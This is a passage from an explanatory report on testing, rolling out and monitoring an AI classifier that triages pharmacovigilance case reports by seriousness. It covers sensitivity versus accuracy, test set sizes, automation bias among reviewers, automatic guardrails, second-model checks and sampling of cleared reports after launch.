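| Error passed between agents | A follow-up letter contradicts the stored case | When the reporter writes again, if ever | Call handlers, if they compare the two |
| Error shared with regulators | Doctors publish cases that the databases do not show | Months or years | Hospitals and researchers |
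| Retraining on its own labels | Test scores improve | At each retraining | Data scientists, who may take it for good news |
| False reports | A burst of reports on one medicine | Days | Signal analysts |
| Rare new harm | Doctors see similar unexplained cases | Weeks to years | Treating doctors, then regulators |
| Loss of staff skill | Slow or inconsistent decisions | When people have to take over | Managers |

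## Testing the tool before review is removed

Once nobody reads the reports labelled non-serious, most of the failures described so far would be hard to detect. The example company should therefore measure its classifier's errors before launch, while assessors still read all 100,000 reports a year and each of the model's labels can be compared with a human one.

### Why accuracy misleads

Sensitivity, or recall, is the share of serious reports that the model labels serious, and the rest are misses. Specificity is the share of non-serious reports that it labels non-serious. Suppose the company is choosing between two models, and the sensitivity of each equals the specificity of the other.

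| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 99% | 90% |
| Specificity | 90% | 99% |
| Serious reports found, of 20,000 | 19,800 | 18,000 |
| Serious reports missed | 200 | 2,000 |
| Non-serious reports labelled serious, of 80,000 | 8,000 | 800 |
| Reports people still read | 27,800 | 18,800 |
| Accuracy | 91.8% | 97.2% |

Accuracy is the share of all labels that are right. Model B is more accurate even though it misses ten times as many serious reports. This is because four in five reports are non-serious, so specificity counts four times as much as sensitivity. A program that labelled every report non-serious would be 80% accurate. Model B also has the higher F1 score, 93% to 83%, because F1 gives false alarms and misses equal weight.

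Comparing the consequences of the errors is more useful. With Model A, people read 9,000 more reports a year, which is about one full-time job at ten minutes each, and they see 1,800 serious reports that would otherwise go unread. Reading five extra reports to find each additional serious one seems worthwhile. Norén, Meldau and Ellenius (2025), in *Critical appraisal of artificial intelligence for rare-event recognition*, recommend setting targets according to the consequences of each kind of error, and they warn that high accuracy can hide a tool's limited value when the event is rare.

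A and B could be the same model with different thresholds. Many classifiers produce a score, and lowering the score at which a report counts as serious reduces misses but increases false alarms. The company should fix that threshold before the final test, because the results hold only for the threshold it tested.

### How many reports a claim needs

The 99% in the table is an assumption. To support a figure like that, the company needs to test the tool on enough serious reports, and it can work out how many with a short calculation.

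If the model misses a share *p* of serious reports, it gets each one right with probability 1 − *p*, and all *n* reports in a test right with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ. A model that misses 1% would get through 299 serious reports without a miss only 4.95% of the time, since 0.99²⁹⁹ = 0.0495. If the model does get through them, either its true miss rate is below 1% or the company had luck that occurs less than one time in 20. Statisticians describe this as 95% confidence that the miss rate is below 1%. In general, the number of reports needed to show with 95% confidence that the miss rate is below *p*, if the model misses none, is the first whole number above ln(0.05) ÷ ln(1 − *p*), or roughly 3 divided by *p*.

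| Claim about the miss rate | Most misses a year if the claim is true | Serious test reports needed, with no misses | Days to receive that many |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 2% | 400 | 149 | 3 |
| Below 1% | 200 | 299 | 6 |
| Below 0.5% | 100 | 598 | 11 |
| Below 0.1% | 20 | 2,995 | 55 |

Non-serious reports do not support this claim, no matter how many the company tests. A supplier that advertises a test on 1,000 reports may have included only 200 serious ones.

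Allowing no misses is also a harsh rule. A very good model that misses one serious report in 1,000 would still miss at least one of the 299, and so fail, about a quarter of the time. A larger test can allow one miss in 473 serious reports, or two in 628, and still support the claim that the miss rate is below 1%. The same model would fail the 628-report test only about 3% of the time. The company has to choose the test size and the permitted number of misses beforehand. If it keeps adding reports until the result looks good, the 95% confidence level no longer holds.

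Model A cannot reliably pass any of these tests, because they require showing a miss rate below 1% and its true rate is 1%. The company would have to accept a looser limit, such as 2%. It would then need about 1,300 serious reports to have a 90% chance of showing that Model A meets that limit.

Published tests are often much smaller. *Improving medication error classification using a reasoning large language model* (2026) describes a model that sorted incident reports by whether they involved a medication error. The model agreed with pharmacists on 192 of 200 reports, or 96%, with a 95% confidence interval from 92.3% to 98.3%. The true rate of disagreement could therefore be anywhere between 1.7% and 7.7%, which would be 1,700 to 7,700 disagreements a year on 100,000 reports.

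The calculation also assumes that the test reports are a random sample of the reports the tool will process. The 299 serious reports that arrive in one week in March would not be a random sample, since many might concern the same few medicines. Sampling from a whole year's reports would be better.

### Building the test set

CIOMS devotes a chapter to validity, and most of its advice on test sets is about keeping the test close to real use. If the tool will read emails, scans and call notes from patients and doctors in several languages, the test has to include all of them.

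The company should test the model on each message as it arrived, because the version in its database is a tidier one that staff wrote after calling the reporter back. Lieber, Gosselt and colleagues (2023), in *Natural language processing for automated triage and prioritization*, had a similar problem at Lareb, the Dutch drug safety centre. They trained a model to pick out reports that need clinical review, and the length of a free-text field was among its most important predictors. But that field also holds follow-up information, which staff request more often for interesting cases. The model may therefore have scored well partly because staff had already taken an interest in the report, and a new report would not yet contain any follow-up information.

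Test reports must also be independent of those used to build the tool. CIOMS wants developers to finalise their design before they see the test set. It also warns about training and test sets that cover the same medicines when the tool will be used on many others. The example company could guard against this by keeping every report on a few medicines out of development and testing on those. A commercial language model may have been trained on published case reports, so the company's own unpublished reports make a safer test.

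Random sampling works for serious reports in general, because one report in five is serious, but it does not work for rare events. CIOMS calculates that if 10% of the reports in a database of a million have a duplicate, a randomly chosen pair has a one in 10 million chance of being duplicates. A random sample of practical size would contain almost no duplicates, so developers enrich the test set by deliberately adding examples of the rare event. The example company would need to do the same for deaths that relatives describe indirectly, or for seizures that appear in the last line of a long email.

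Enrichment distorts the results in two ways. First, it inflates precision, the share of the model's alerts that are right. At the example company, 19,800 of Model A's 27,800 alerts would be right, or 71%. In a test set that was half serious and half non-serious, the same model's precision would be 91%.

The second problem affects sensitivity and is the more serious one for a tool used without review. Suppose the company collects serious reports by searching for words such as "hospital" and "died". If 90% of serious reports contain one of these words, and the model misses 0.2% of those and 8.2% of the rest, its true miss rate is 1%. The test would give 0.2%, because the search left out the reports that the model misses most often. Norén and colleagues list a lack of difficult examples among the main reasons why tests of rare-event tools give overly optimistic results.

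The way known duplicates were found can bias a test set, and even careful researchers struggle to avoid this. *A Scalable Predictive Modeling Approach to Duplicate Detection in Pharmacovigilance* (Barrett, Erlanson and colleagues, 2026), the journal version of the VigiBase study described earlier, used five outside test sets to measure how many duplicates its detector finds. One came from the FDA's own detection system, with a single reviewer confirming each group, so it could not include duplicates that the system had missed. Most of the pairs from the Dutch, Spanish and British regulators came from a database field that links a report to its earlier case number, and the new detector also uses such links as a clue. Barrett and colleagues acknowledge this overlap and account for it. A company should keep a random test set to measure overall rates and a second set enriched with difficult cases,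 and report the results separately.

Each subgroup needs a large enough test sample of its own. In the earlier example, 1,000 of the 20,000 serious reports were in one language. A random test of 299 serious reports would include about 15 of them, and if the tool got all 15 right, the company could claim only that the tool's miss rate in that language was below 18%. To claim a miss rate below 1%, the company would need 299 serious reports in that language, which would take almost four months to arrive.

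### Where the right answers come from

The test compares the model's labels with a reference standard, the set of answers that the company treats as correct. In drug safety, those answers usually come from people, and people disagree. In the Swedish test described earlier, one experienced assessor found only 74% of the serious reports and another found only 77%.

Errors in the reference standard can badly distort the result. If assessors had wrongly marked 2% of the 299 test reports as serious, a perfect model would appear to miss six of them. CIOMS recommends a written guideline for labelling, more than one assessor for at least part of the data, and assessors who do not know the model's answers. If the company uses old labels, it should discard those that followed outdated rules.

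The company will want a senior assessor to settle each disagreement between the model and the reference standard. In the study of medication errors, pharmacists and the model disagreed on eight incidents, and some were ambiguous enough that either answer was reasonable. But reviewing only the disagreements favours the model, because the review can change an apparent miss into a correct answer and cannot reveal a mistake that appears in both the model's answer and the reference standard. The senior assessor should also reread a random sample of the reports on which the model and the reference standard agreed.

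CIOMS wants the pass mark to take account of how well people do the same task. The company probably doesn't know this, since few companies reread reports that an assessor has marked non-serious. It can find out by having two other assessors independently label a random sample of past reports. Model A has 99% sensitivity, so it misses 1% of serious reports. That is an improvement if the present process misses 3%, but it is more than three times worse, and would be hard to defend, if the present process misses 0.3%. A keyword search is a useful second comparison, because a language model that barely beats it is not worth its extra risks.

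Someone should also read every miss to see whether the error was obvious. CIOMS gives the example of a tool that removes patients' names from reports. If it leaves in a full name after "Mr", users will stop trusting it, however good its overall score. But even an expert might hesitate over "AF", which could be a patient's initials or an abbreviation for atrial fibrillation. Similarly, a classifier that misses a report containing the words "she died" should fail the test, whatever its miss rate.

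### From a silent run to sampled review

A test on past reports cannot show how well the tool will perform on future ones, or whether the software around it works. CIOMS ties the gradual reduction of human review to indicators set in advance, but lets the company choose the stages and numbers. The example company could use the following route, with invented figures.

| Stage | What happens | Condition for moving on |
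|---|---|---|
| Silent run | The model labels every new report, but nobody sees the labels and staff work as before | At least 3,000 serious reports, no more than 45 missed, no missed deaths |
| Full review | Staff see the label and confirm or correct it before it takes effect | The same again, and no late report caused by the software |
| Sampled review | Staff read every report labelled serious and a random share of the others, starting at half | A fixed number of reports read at each share, with misses within the limit |

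If the tool misses no more than 45 of 3,000 serious reports, the result supports a miss rate below 2%. Model A would miss about 30, so it should pass comfortably. At 55 serious reports a day, the silent run would last about eight weeks.

The silent run gives the least biased measurement, because assessors judge each report without knowing the model's answer. It also tests the model under live conditions, including scans that fail to load and medicines launched since the company collected its test set. A company using a language model can send some reports through twice to check that the model gives them the same labels both times.

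Full review tests the working process but is poor at measuring misses, because an assessor who sees "non-serious" on the screen may accept it. The silent run provides a check. If it shows that Model A misses 200 serious reports a year, assessors should be correcting about four a week. If they correct only one, it is probably because they have stopped reading closely, not because the model has improved. Hiding the label on a random tenth of reports would help to show which explanation is right.

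Staff find fewer misses as the share of labels they sample falls. If they sampled half of the roughly 72,000 non-serious labels, they would find about 100 misses a year. At 5% they would find about ten, or two or three in three months. Three months with few or no misses would then be weak evidence that the tool is working well, so each reduction in the share should depend on how many reports staff have read, not how much time has passed. Once the share reaches the level the company means to keep, the sample becomes part of routine monitoring.

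Before the silent run starts, the company should write down all of these conditions and the results that would require it to return to the previous stage. By the time the results arrive, managers may already have counted the savings in next year's budget and be inclined to accept a miss rate slightly over the limit.

The translation assistant described earlier, whose team may also move to sampled review, shows how hard it is to choose a good condition. The team cites the low correction rate and a BLEU score of 0.6, which the tool reached within six months and the team treats as human quality. BLEU measures how much of a translation's wording overlaps with a reference translation, on a scale from 0 to 1. "I stayed in overnight" could score reasonably well against "they kept me in overnight", although it no longer conveys that the patient was kept in hospital. The correction rate has a similar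 weakness if it counts a changed comma the same as a missing hospital stay that a reviewer put back. Before moving to sampling, the team would need to know how often an uncorrected translation would have changed the seriousness or medical meaning of a case.

### What published tests show

The review *Advancing pharmacovigilance through artificial intelligence* concludes that the evidence on AI in drug safety is still mostly retrospective, with uneven testing on outside data. Studies of the three tasks most relevant to use without human review support this conclusion.

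**Triage.** The closest published case to the example company is the model that Lieber and colleagues built, because Lareb stores reports without clinical review if they do not need it. Trained assessors decide which reports need review. The researchers used 49,928 reports from 2019 to 2022, of which assessors had marked 36.5% as needing review. They measured the model by AUC, the probability that it ranks a randomly chosen report that needs review above one that does not. Random ranking would score 0.5. The model scored 0.921, against 0.75 for a Lareb model published in 2022. Part of the gain may come from an easier task, since Lareb had changed its definition of a report that needs review, and such reports had made up only 4.7% of the earlier data.

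An AUC describes ranking, so it does not show how many reports the model would miss at a given threshold. The paper also gives an accuracy of 84.8%, a precision of 89.3% and a recall of 86.4%. These figures are consistent only if the last two describe the reports that did *not* need review. In that case, the model found about 82% of the reports that did need review, and nearly one in five of them would have gone into the database unread. The researchers chose a threshold that gives equal weight to sensitivity and specificity, which few companies would want for unchecked triage. A lower threshold would miss fewer reports. The researchers propose using the model to decide which reports to read first, and say that assessors still need to review them. The work is several years old, and current language models would probably do better.

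Data extraction sometimes comes before triage, since a classifier may read fields that another tool has filled in. In the CIOMS report's trial of GPT-4 for extraction, the share of correct answers ranged from 85% to 100% across fields for reports from clinical studies, and from 60% to 100% for those from patient support programmes, which companies run to help people use their medicines. An average across fields can hide one that is wrong four times in ten. Staff checked every field, so the trial did not test unchecked use.

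The duplicate detection tool at the regulator with 28 million reports has the strongest record. In an early study it found 77% of known duplicate pairs among vaccine reports but only 13% among reports on biologics. Nearly all the pairs it flagged in both sets were true duplicates. After more development, its F1 exceeded 0.9 in some tests on drug reports, and medical reviewers then labelled the duplicates among 2,300 reports for a final validation. The new pipeline beat the regulator's existing methods, and the regulator approved it for live use. The early results show that performance on one kind of product can be a poor predictor of performance on another. CIOMS also notes that nobody had yet studied how removing the flagged reports affects signal detection, the use that no person would check.

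The new VigiBase detector found between 80% and 85% of known vaccine duplicates, depending on the test set, and between 40% and 86% of known drug duplicates. The older method found between 24% and 53%. Precision matters more for unchecked use, and for drugs it was 54%. If software deleted one report from every flagged pair, nearly half of the deletions could remove a genuine report. CIOMS says that an organisation may flag pairs generously when a person will check each one, but should be more conservative when software removes duplicates automatically. Duplicate removal is a good candidate for running unchecked only if the company sets and tests a stricter threshold for that purpose.

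**Dismissing signals.** In the CIOMS study on migraine drugs, the method dismissed some signals outright and also cut the number of cases needing manual review by between 15% and 26%. CIOMS does not report how many of the dismissed signals were real, which is the figure that matters for unchecked use. The percentages of signals dismissed (20.00%, 14.29% and 13.33%) equal one in five, one in seven and two in 15, so they may be based on very few signals. The method also sets aside a report if the patient took another medicine whose label lists the reaction. The report about the woman in Lyon would not count as evidence against her blood pressure tablet if the label of her sleeping pill listed fainting.

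CIOMS recommends testing the tool on historical signals, which would supply that figure if the tool saw only the data available at the time and the company counted how many signals it closed. Public reference sets make this possible. One widely used set has only 165 true links between medicines and harms, and a Japanese set from 2024 has 127. *Development of a European Union Time-Indexed Reference Dataset* describes a much larger set that also records when each reaction became known, so a tester can give the tool only earlier data. If a tool wrongly dismissed none of the 165 links, that would support an error rate below 1.8%. This rate would be respectable for seriousness labels, but for signals it would mean the tool could dismiss nearly one real danger in 50.

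## What a reviewer catches and what can replace one

When assessors stop reading the reports that the model labels non-serious, the loss of safety depends on how many of the model's mistakes they would have caught. Testing the model does not measure this. Few published studies measure it for case reports, so most of the evidence comes from studies of doctors, radiologists and pharmacists who check similar outputs.

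### Why reviewers miss errors

Automation bias is the tendency to accept an automated recommendation and disregard information that contradicts it. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment in which Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms with suggestions from what the radiologists believed was a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which gave the radiologists a reason to trust the system. Of the other 40, 12 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated about 80% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 20% when it was wrong. Very experienced radiologists' accuracy fell from 82% to 46%. The researchers simulated the AI and made it wrong far more often than a company would tolerate, so the percentages may not carry over to real work.

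*Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* cites a simulated diagnosis study in which wrong advice made 223 health professionals less accurate than they were without help. People also defer more to a tool when its answer is hard to verify, and explanations sometimes increase their trust in a wrong answer. A language model that writes a fluent paragraph on why a report is non-serious could therefore make an assessor less likely to disagree.

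People also miss things more often when those things are rare, which psychologists call the low prevalence effect. *The optimal use of computer aided detection to find low prevalence cancers* describes a laboratory experiment by Wolfe and colleagues in which participants missed 7% of visual targets when a target appeared half the time, 16% when it appeared 10% of the time and 30% when it appeared 1% of the time. In mammography, *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It* reports that readers missed cancers at 1% prevalence that they found at 50%. Airport screeners show the effect too, and *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* calls it stubborn. However, *Visual Search of Experts in Medical Image Reading* found no effect, even in novices, possibly because the task was fairly easy.

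Model A, the example company's classifier, labels 72,200 reports a year as non-serious, but about one in 360 of them is actually serious. That is rarer than any target in Wolfe's experiment. Assessors who read a text from beginning to end may be less likely to miss rare targets than people who scan an image. But a better model would make the assessors' job harder, because its errors would be rarer and they would have more reason to trust it. AHRQ, the US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality, calls it vigilance decrement when people grow less watchful over time because a system is rarely wrong.

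### Trials with language models

PC Med Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses* describes a 2025 simulation in which Biro and colleagues gave 20 primary care physicians 18 patient messages with replies drafted by AI. Four of the drafts contained errors. According to epocrates, a medical reference service, between 13 and 15 of the doctors dealt inadequately with the errors, and doctors submitted 35% to 45% of the faulty drafts without edits. Yet 75% of the doctors considered the drafts safe. More than one draft in five was faulty, so the doctors didn't miss the errors because they were rare.

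The randomised trial *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* compared the notes of doctors who had the chatbot's help with those of doctors who did not, and a classifier could barely tell the two sets of notes apart. This suggests that doctors were not simply copying the chatbot's assessments, but it doesn't show that they would have caught a wrong one.

Adding a person to an AI system also does not guarantee that the final judgement will be as good as the better of the person's and the AI's. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* cites a randomised study of written cases in which access to GPT-4 did not significantly improve doctors' diagnostic reasoning, although the model did well by itself.

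### Errors in manual case processing

Reviewers also make mistakes when no AI is involved. The closest figure to a manual error rate for case processing comes from Hakim and colleagues, who needed reliable English translations of 210 Japanese case reports to test their model. Bilingual drug safety experts reviewed the translations already in GSK's database, which an outside contractor had produced, and accepted only 125 (60%) as correct. This figure does not separate minor errors from those that changed the meaning of a case.

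Reviewers' judgements also vary. *Trust but Verify* (Ball, Talal and colleagues, 2024) cites an FDA study in which three people judged how likely it was that a drug had caused the reported reaction. Even after the researchers reduced the scale to two categories, all three agreed on only 61% of reports. The two experienced Swedish assessors described earlier each missed about a quarter of the serious reports in their test. In the neighbouring field of pharmacy, *Effects of AI Assistance Timing on Pharmacists' Trust* notes that the error rate in dispensing medicines can exceed 1%.

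The table applies catch rates from the studies above to the 200 serious reports that Model A mislabels each year. None of the studies involved reading case reports, so the results are a plausible range and not a forecast.

| Source of the catch rate | Share caught | Caught, of 200 | Still missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laboratory search, target present 1% of the time | 70% | 140 | 60 |
| Very experienced radiologists given a wrong suggestion | 46% | 91 | 109 |
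| Doctors editing faulty AI drafts | about 30% | 60 | 140 |
| Inexperienced radiologists given a wrong suggestion | 20% | 40 | 160 |

Assessors would have to read all 72,200 reports to find these, or between about 500 and 1,800 reports for each one caught. By comparison, choosing Model A over Model B required five extra readings for each additional serious report. Full review therefore takes a lot of reading for each report it catches, and it probably still misses some.

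### Whether to rely on reviewers

According to AHRQ PSNet's summary, *The limits of clinician vigilance as an AI safety bulwark* (2024), Adler-Milstein, Redelmeier and Wachter argued in JAMA in 2024 that human vigilance is an unreliable safeguard for AI in health care. They added that better design could make it more effective. Toro-Tobon (2026), in *Clinician in the loop*, argues that relying on clinician review shifts responsibility for safety from developers to doctors. A doctor who overrides the tool has to justify the decision and may be liable if the tool was right. A drug safety assessor faces a milder version of this, because confirming "non-serious" takes a click, while changing it starts a 15-day deadline and creates work for colleagues.

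Christopher Myers of Johns Hopkins calls the burden on doctors "almost superhuman" in Johns Hopkins Medicine's *Rx* (2025). The Regulatory Review's *Improving Regulatory Oversight of Medical AI* (2026) describes Price's proposal that clinicians should have clear and limited roles while they remain in the loop. In the longer term, Price proposes, regulators should evaluate AI systems as independent tools that can work where medical expertise is scarce. For the example company, this would mean setting the pass mark for the model and its automatic checks together, without counting on a reviewer to correct the result.

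The FDA's experience is more favourable to human checking. Ball and colleagues report that the agency's safety reviewers accepted a duplicate detector because they could verify a suggested duplicate fairly easily by comparing two reports. The reviewers did not accept a tool that estimated whether a drug had caused a reaction, because they still had to assess every case themselves and it saved them little work. They also distrusted a filter meant to separate reports with enough information to assess from the rest, because it might misclassify an important one. Ball and colleagues conclude that predictions of this kind need either a perfect algorithm or a validation process that limits their benefits.

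These two positions conflict less than they seem to. Several FDA reviewers described the duplicate detector as a second check on their own search, and one said it had found duplicates they would have missed. A suggestion that arrives after people have made up their minds is less likely to bias them. The sceptics mainly worry about people who see the machine's answer first and have to spot its rare errors.

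The example company's "non-serious" label also takes more work to verify than its "serious" label. To verify "serious", an assessor needs to find one phrase, such as "they kept me in until the morning". To verify "non-serious", the assessor has to read the whole report, which is the work the company wanted to save. "Trust but verify" is therefore practical for "serious" labels, which people already check, but laborious for "non-serious" labels, which go unchecked. For the "non-serious" label, the company needs automatic checks, with people reading only the reports that those checks select and the samples they draw after launch.

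### Automatic substitutes

| Substitute | Input | Rule | Output | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Validity check | Codes, dates and drug names in the finished case | Each must exist and be possible | Pass, or hold for correction | Plausible errors pass |
| List of errors that must never occur | Source text and finished case | Any listed contradiction blocks the case | Pass, or block | It covers only errors that someone thought of and software can recognise |
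| Grounding in the source | Each extracted fact and the source text | The model must quote a supporting passage, which software then looks up | Fact with its quotation, or a blank | It cannot reveal omissions |
| Confidence threshold | The model's score for each report | Doubtful reports go to a person | Automatic label, or human decision | Confident errors pass |
| Second model | The original report | If either model finds it serious, a person reads it | Agreed label, or referral | Both models can make the same error |
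| Safe default | A missing, garbled or doubtful answer | Treat the report as serious | Place in the 15-day queue | Extra reading, and a breakdown can look like a busy week |

Validity checks are inexpensive to run and give the same answer every time. They can reject a MedDRA code that does not exist, a reaction dated next year or a medicine that is in no dictionary. But they miss entries that are valid but wrong or too vague, such as *liver disorder* for a patient with liver failure, or 4 March when a French patient wrote 03/04 for 3 April. The checks should hold an odd value, such as an extreme dose, for a person to review and never change it. Staff also need to know what the checks cover. *When Silence Signals Safety*, an editorial on prescription checking, warns that people may take the absence of an alert as confirmation that an order is correct.

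Grounding ties each statement to the text it came from. It would stop a model from inventing a hospital stay, because the model would have to produce a passage that mentions one. A related technique, retrieval-augmented generation, gives the model selected documents to work from, and CIOMS lists it among the defences against invented content. But *Confident but unsupported* points out that a response can cite valid records and still overstate indirect evidence.

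Grounding also protects serious labels better than non-serious ones, because the model can quote a passage that makes a case serious but has nothing to quote when no such passage exists. The company could have the model answer each legal criterion separately (death, danger to life, hospital admission and so on). That would make a careless answer less likely, but the model still couldn't support a "no" with a quotation.

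### Three guardrails at GSK

Hakim and colleagues built the most detailed published example of such checks in drug safety, for the translation model described earlier. (Scientific Reports published the study in 2025, but the figures here come from the 2024 version.) The model translated Japanese reports that mixed free text with coded fields. The researchers divided guardrails into hard ones, which give a yes or no, and soft ones, which estimate how likely an error is. They borrowed the term "never event" from British and American hospitals, where it means a serious and wholly preventable incident, and applied it to drug names that the model made up or mistranslated.

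The first guardrail is a soft one that checks incoming documents. Software converts each document into a list of numbers that represents its content and measures its distance from the most similar case reports in the training data. A document far from all of them is probably not a case report, so the system can discard it or pass it to a person. The researchers tested this on 80 genuine reports and 25 other texts, including 14 Wikipedia articles and seven fake case reports, and the guardrail separated the two groups with an AUC of 0.80.

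A filter of this kind is useful for flagging documents but too weak for discarding them unread. It might discard the refund email that mentioned a side effect in passing, because that email is quite unlike a typical case report.

The hard guardrail searches the Japanese source and the English output for every name in GSK's drug dictionary and flags any drug that appears in only one of the two texts. It treats brand and generic names of the same drug as equivalent. A flagged case leaves the normal process and goes to automatic correction or human review. The guardrail would catch the swap of hydroxyzine for hydralazine, since each name would appear in only one text.

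In 20 randomly selected cases, the guardrail caught every drug name that the model had invented. Even if all 20 cases had contained one, that result would be compatible with a true miss rate of up to about 14%. The rule gives a better reason for confidence, because it must flag any invented name that is in the dictionary but not in the source. The rule would miss an invented name that is in no dictionary.

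Misspellings got through for a similar reason. If the model spelled a drug correctly in one sentence and wrongly in another, the correct spelling satisfied the check. The researchers also used MedDRA to run the same comparison on side effects, but it often reported mismatches even in the contractor's translations. They suggest this is because the names of side effects contain more ordinary words than drug names do. A company that blocked every such mismatch would send many good cases back to people.

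The last guardrail estimates the model's uncertainty word by word. A language model assigns probabilities to the possible next words (strictly, pieces of words), and the guardrail measures how widely those probabilities are spread. It then highlights the least certain passages for a reviewer. When the researchers averaged the scores over whole cases, clinically accurate translations had higher uncertainty than inaccurate ones, and translations with the right drug information also tended to have higher uncertainty. The researchers suggest that the model may have been more confident in the cases it was more likely to get wrong. If the company had sent only the least certain translations to people, it would have tended to pick the accurate ones.

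Many errors lay outside all three rules. The experts marked only 73 of the 210 translations (35%) as clinically accurate. They found that 16% had wrong doses, 23% had errors in the time between dose and reaction, and 6% had errors about what happened when the patient stopped or restarted the drug. The name check cannot detect any of these. Hakim and colleagues list stopping and restarting errors among the never events they have yet to tackle. A current model would probably make far fewer errors, but the name check would still miss these kinds.

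The researchers, whose study GSK funded, present the guardrails as support for human review and expect some tasks to still need people. They also give a good reason to run hard checks before a person sees the text, which is that a reviewer who corrects an invented drug name may later remember the false name as true.

For the example company, a short list of never events could include a non-serious label on a report that mentions a death, a medicine in the finished case that does not appear in the source, and a report that arrives but doesn't enter any queue. Software can test for all of these, but it can't detect something that nobody put on the list. An attentive reader might, so removing the reader is a real loss, especially for new medicines.

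### Sending doubtful cases to people

CIOMS describes an arrangement in which an AI system flags difficult cases to a specialist. If the example company sent assessors the 5% of non-serious labels with the least certain scores, they would read about 3,600 reports a year, which would take 600 hours. If half of the 200 mislabelled reports fell in this group, one report in 36 would be serious, compared with one in 360 among all non-serious labels. Assessors would read far fewer reports than if they checked every non-serious label and, if the low prevalence effect applies to case reports, would also catch a larger share of the serious ones they read.

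If the scores are uninformative, the same 3,600 reports will contain only about ten of the 200. GSK's experience shows that the result can be this bad or worse. Before relying on a threshold, the company should therefore count how many of the serious reports that the model missed in testing fell in the doubtful group. It can also run each report through the model several times and refer those that get different labels to a reviewer, but this won't find errors that the model repeats every time, such as misreading the same phrase.

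### A second model as checker

In the simplest arrangement, two models read every report, and a person reads any report that either model labels serious. A serious report goes unread by a person only if both models miss it. The combined miss rate is the first model's miss rate multiplied by the share of its missed reports that the second model also misses.

| Share of the first model's misses that the second repeats | Combined miss rate | Serious reports missed a year |
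|---|---|---|
| 1% (independent errors) | 0.01% | 2 |
| 10% | 0.1% | 20 |
| 40% | 0.4% | 80 |
| 100% (identical errors) | 1% | 200 |

Each model misses 1% of serious reports in every row. A supplier that multiplies 1% by 1% and advertises a miss rate of one in 10,000 is assuming that the models err independently, which is unlikely because some reports are harder than others. In the earlier example, nine in ten serious reports contained an obvious word such as "hospital", and the model missed 0.2% of those but 8.2% of the rest. If a second model has the same strengths and weaknesses but otherwise errs independently, it will repeat 8.2% of the first model's misses on the hard reports. The pair will then miss about 13 reports a year, nearly all of them hard, instead of the two that full independence would give.

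In the same example, a word search would find only 36 of the 200 missed reports, because the other 164 contain none of the search words.

Real pairs of models probably miss more of the same reports than this. Two models may have learned from much the same text, and if an app cuts a message off at 500 characters, both will miss a seizure mentioned after that point. The second model should therefore work from the original message, not the first model's translation or summary, and without the first model's answer. A different kind of model may help more than a stronger one of the same kind. EMA's preference for transparent models already gives the company reason to test a simpler classifier, which could serve as the second model if it misses different reports from the first.

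Published results suggest that extra models help but leave many errors. In *A Multiagent Large Language Model Framework for Emergency Treatment Recommendation*, a study on stroke, a system of several agents had lower average rates of invented content (20.6% versus 33.6%) and omissions (24.5% versus 38.5%) than a single model. *Does generative AI mean the "end of history" for pharmacovigilance automation?* describes a MedDRA coding system that proposes candidate codes and then checks its own choices. Its accuracy is 87% to 90%, so 10% to 13% of its codes are still wrong after the self-check.

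People and models may complement each other better. *Deployment protocol and base model jointly determine residual risk* cites a study across 16 specialties in which pharmacists working with a language model were 1.5 times better at detecting serious harm than pharmacists alone. It also cites tests in which six language models often failed to notice that a record belonged to the wrong patient. Comparing identity numbers would catch many of these mismatches, so a second model should not replace a simple rule that works.

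The company can measure the overlap by giving the second model the reports that the first one missed. A silent run with 3,000 serious reports would supply about 30 such reports. If the second model missed three of the 30, the best estimate of the overlap would be 10%, but the true figure could be as high as about a quarter, which would mean 50 missed reports a year.

The second model also adds false alarms. If each model independently labels 8,000 non-serious reports as serious, people will have to read 15,200 such reports instead of 8,000. The extra reading would take about 1,200 hours a year, compared with 12,000 for full review. Even if the second model repeated 40% of the first one's misses, the two together would leave 80 serious reports undetected, which is within the range that human reviewers might leave.

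### Safe defaults

Every check needs a rule for what happens when it fails or gives no clear result. At the example company, a missing answer, an answer in the wrong format or a score near the threshold should put the report in the serious queue, where a person will read it. This would have prevented the earlier failure in which a supplier's content restrictions sent overdose reports to the 90-day queue.

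When the AI is uncertain, the safe choice depends on the task. A possible duplicate should stay in the database as a separate report, because a wrong merge is harder to notice than a missed duplicate. A doubtful signal should stay open. If a drug name is uncertain, neither candidate is safe to choose, so the case has to wait for a person while its reporting deadline approaches.

Treating unanswered reports as serious adds reading time. If 3% of the company's 100,000 reports a year came back without a usable answer, assessors would spend about 500 hours reading them. If the model stopped answering altogether, all 274 reports a day would join the serious queue, which normally receives about 76. Reading them would take 46 hours a day, and a report of a death could wait behind dozens of reports of mild rashes. The software should therefore keep the unanswered reports in a separate list and use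 the word search to put the most alarming ones first.

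## Monitoring the tool after launch

Automatic checks act on one report at a time, so they do not show whether the model still misses only 1% of serious reports six months after launch. Counting assessors' corrections does not show this either, because the missed reports are all among those the model has cleared, which nobody reviews. The count would look steady even if misses rose fivefold.

### Sampling the cleared pile

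Someone therefore has to read a random sample of the cleared reports. Model A clears 72,200 reports a year, and 200 of them, or 0.28%, are serious. By the same calculation as in the pre-launch test, the company must read about 1,080 cleared reports to have a 95% chance of finding at least one miss. Much smaller samples reveal little. A reviewer who reads 100 a month will find no misses in three months out of four, and would find none in one month out of four even if the model missed five times as many.

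Suppose the model's sensitivity falls from 99% to 95%. It then misses 1,000 serious reports a year, and these rise to 1.4% of the reports it clears. A monthly sample of 500 cleared reports takes about 83 hours to read and would contain 1.4 misses on average before the fall and about 7 after it. The company has to decide how many misses in a sample should trigger an alarm.

| Alarm if the sample contains | False alarm in a given month | At least one false alarm in a year | Fall to 95% caught in the first month |
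|---|---|---|---|
| 3 or more misses | 16% | 88% | 97% |
| 4 or more | 5% | 47% | 91% |
| 5 or more | 1.4% | 15% | 81% |
| 6 or more | 0.3% | 4% | 68% |

Setting the alarm at five is a reasonable compromise. At three, it would go off falsely in most years, and staff would soon stop taking it seriously. At six, more real falls in performance would continue for another month, and in each month at 95%, about 67 extra serious reports would end up in the slow queue or in no queue.

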